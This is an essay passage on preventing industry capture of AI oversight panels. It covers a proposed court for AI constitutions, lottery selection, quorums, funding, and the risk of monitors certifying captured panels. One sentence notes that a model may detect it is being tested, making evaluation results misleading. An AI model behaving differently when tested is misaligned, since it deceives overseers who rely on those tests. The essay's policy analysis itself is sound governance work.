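In *Courts for AI Constitutions* (2026), Darmon and Reed propose a faster court for a related problem, the vagueness of the principles that AI companies write for their models. Five to seven full-time staff would decide hard cases, accept written arguments from the public and publish opinions that guide later cases. Darmon and Reed contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board issued fewer than 250 decisions in five years, partly because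 its members worked part time, and each ruling applied only to nearly identical posts.

Precedent is the most useful part of this proposal for an oversight panel. Once a court had ruled that funding an institute creates an affiliation with its staff, drafters could add the ruling to the panel's formula, and software could apply it from then on. Darmon and Reed would place their court inside the AI company by default, because its rulings have to change the model, but a court that judges whether a panel is independent of the company should be outside it.

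Choosing members by lot would weaken the influence of whoever makes appointments. Suppose the panel draws its 15 members at random from 60 qualified experts, 15 of whom depend on a company. The company has about a 0.6% chance of getting a majority of eight, but about a 12% chance of getting at least six, which is enough to win a vote when only a bare quorum attends. A lottery therefore works better with a higher quorum. If half of the 60 depend on the company, it gets a majority half of the time, so companies would have a reason to influence who qualifies for the pool. Keeping the pool independent may be the harder problem in a field where many experts have worked at one of a few companies.

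Frequent rotation has mixed effects. A single non-renewable term removes members' incentive to please the appointing authority, but makes them think sooner about their next job. Members who serve only briefly also know less and depend more on what companies and staff tell them.

Hiring independent staff is the most direct way to address the dependence on information. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society and funding it independently of industry. One interviewee said that some government roles exist only if an outside party pays for them, so the source of the funding matters. A panel with its own engineers could run its own tests, although those results could also be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested.

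A budget is one of the few items here that software could partly protect. A law could fix the panel's funding for five years, or set a levy on AI companies by a formula that the panel's decisions don't affect. A program could then release each payment automatically or report any that were late. The legislature could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public.

### The danger of a clean report

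A monitor could make capture worse by certifying that a captured panel follows its rules. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the US railroad regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The letter shows why an industry might want a regulator that looks strict, though Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer expected and doesn't prove that the commission served the railroads. With a mathematical proof that it follows all its rules, a captured panel would look stricter than the commission Olney described.

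The best reply is that a captured panel already gets credibility from its members' titles and its formal procedures. A monitor at least makes some of that credibility depend on facts that others can check. It also blocks quicker methods of capture, such as packing a meeting with acting members, and leaves a company with the slower work of cultivating ministers, experts and staff. More people learn of that work, and it has more time to fail.

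This reply is convincing only if the public knows what the monitor does not check. Each report should state, next to the rules that held, that nobody has checked who chose the agenda, where the members got their information or where they hope to work next. Readers may skip this warning, and companies will leave it out of their press releases. It would be safer for an outside group to publish the reports, because the panel would gain the most from a short one that says "no violations".
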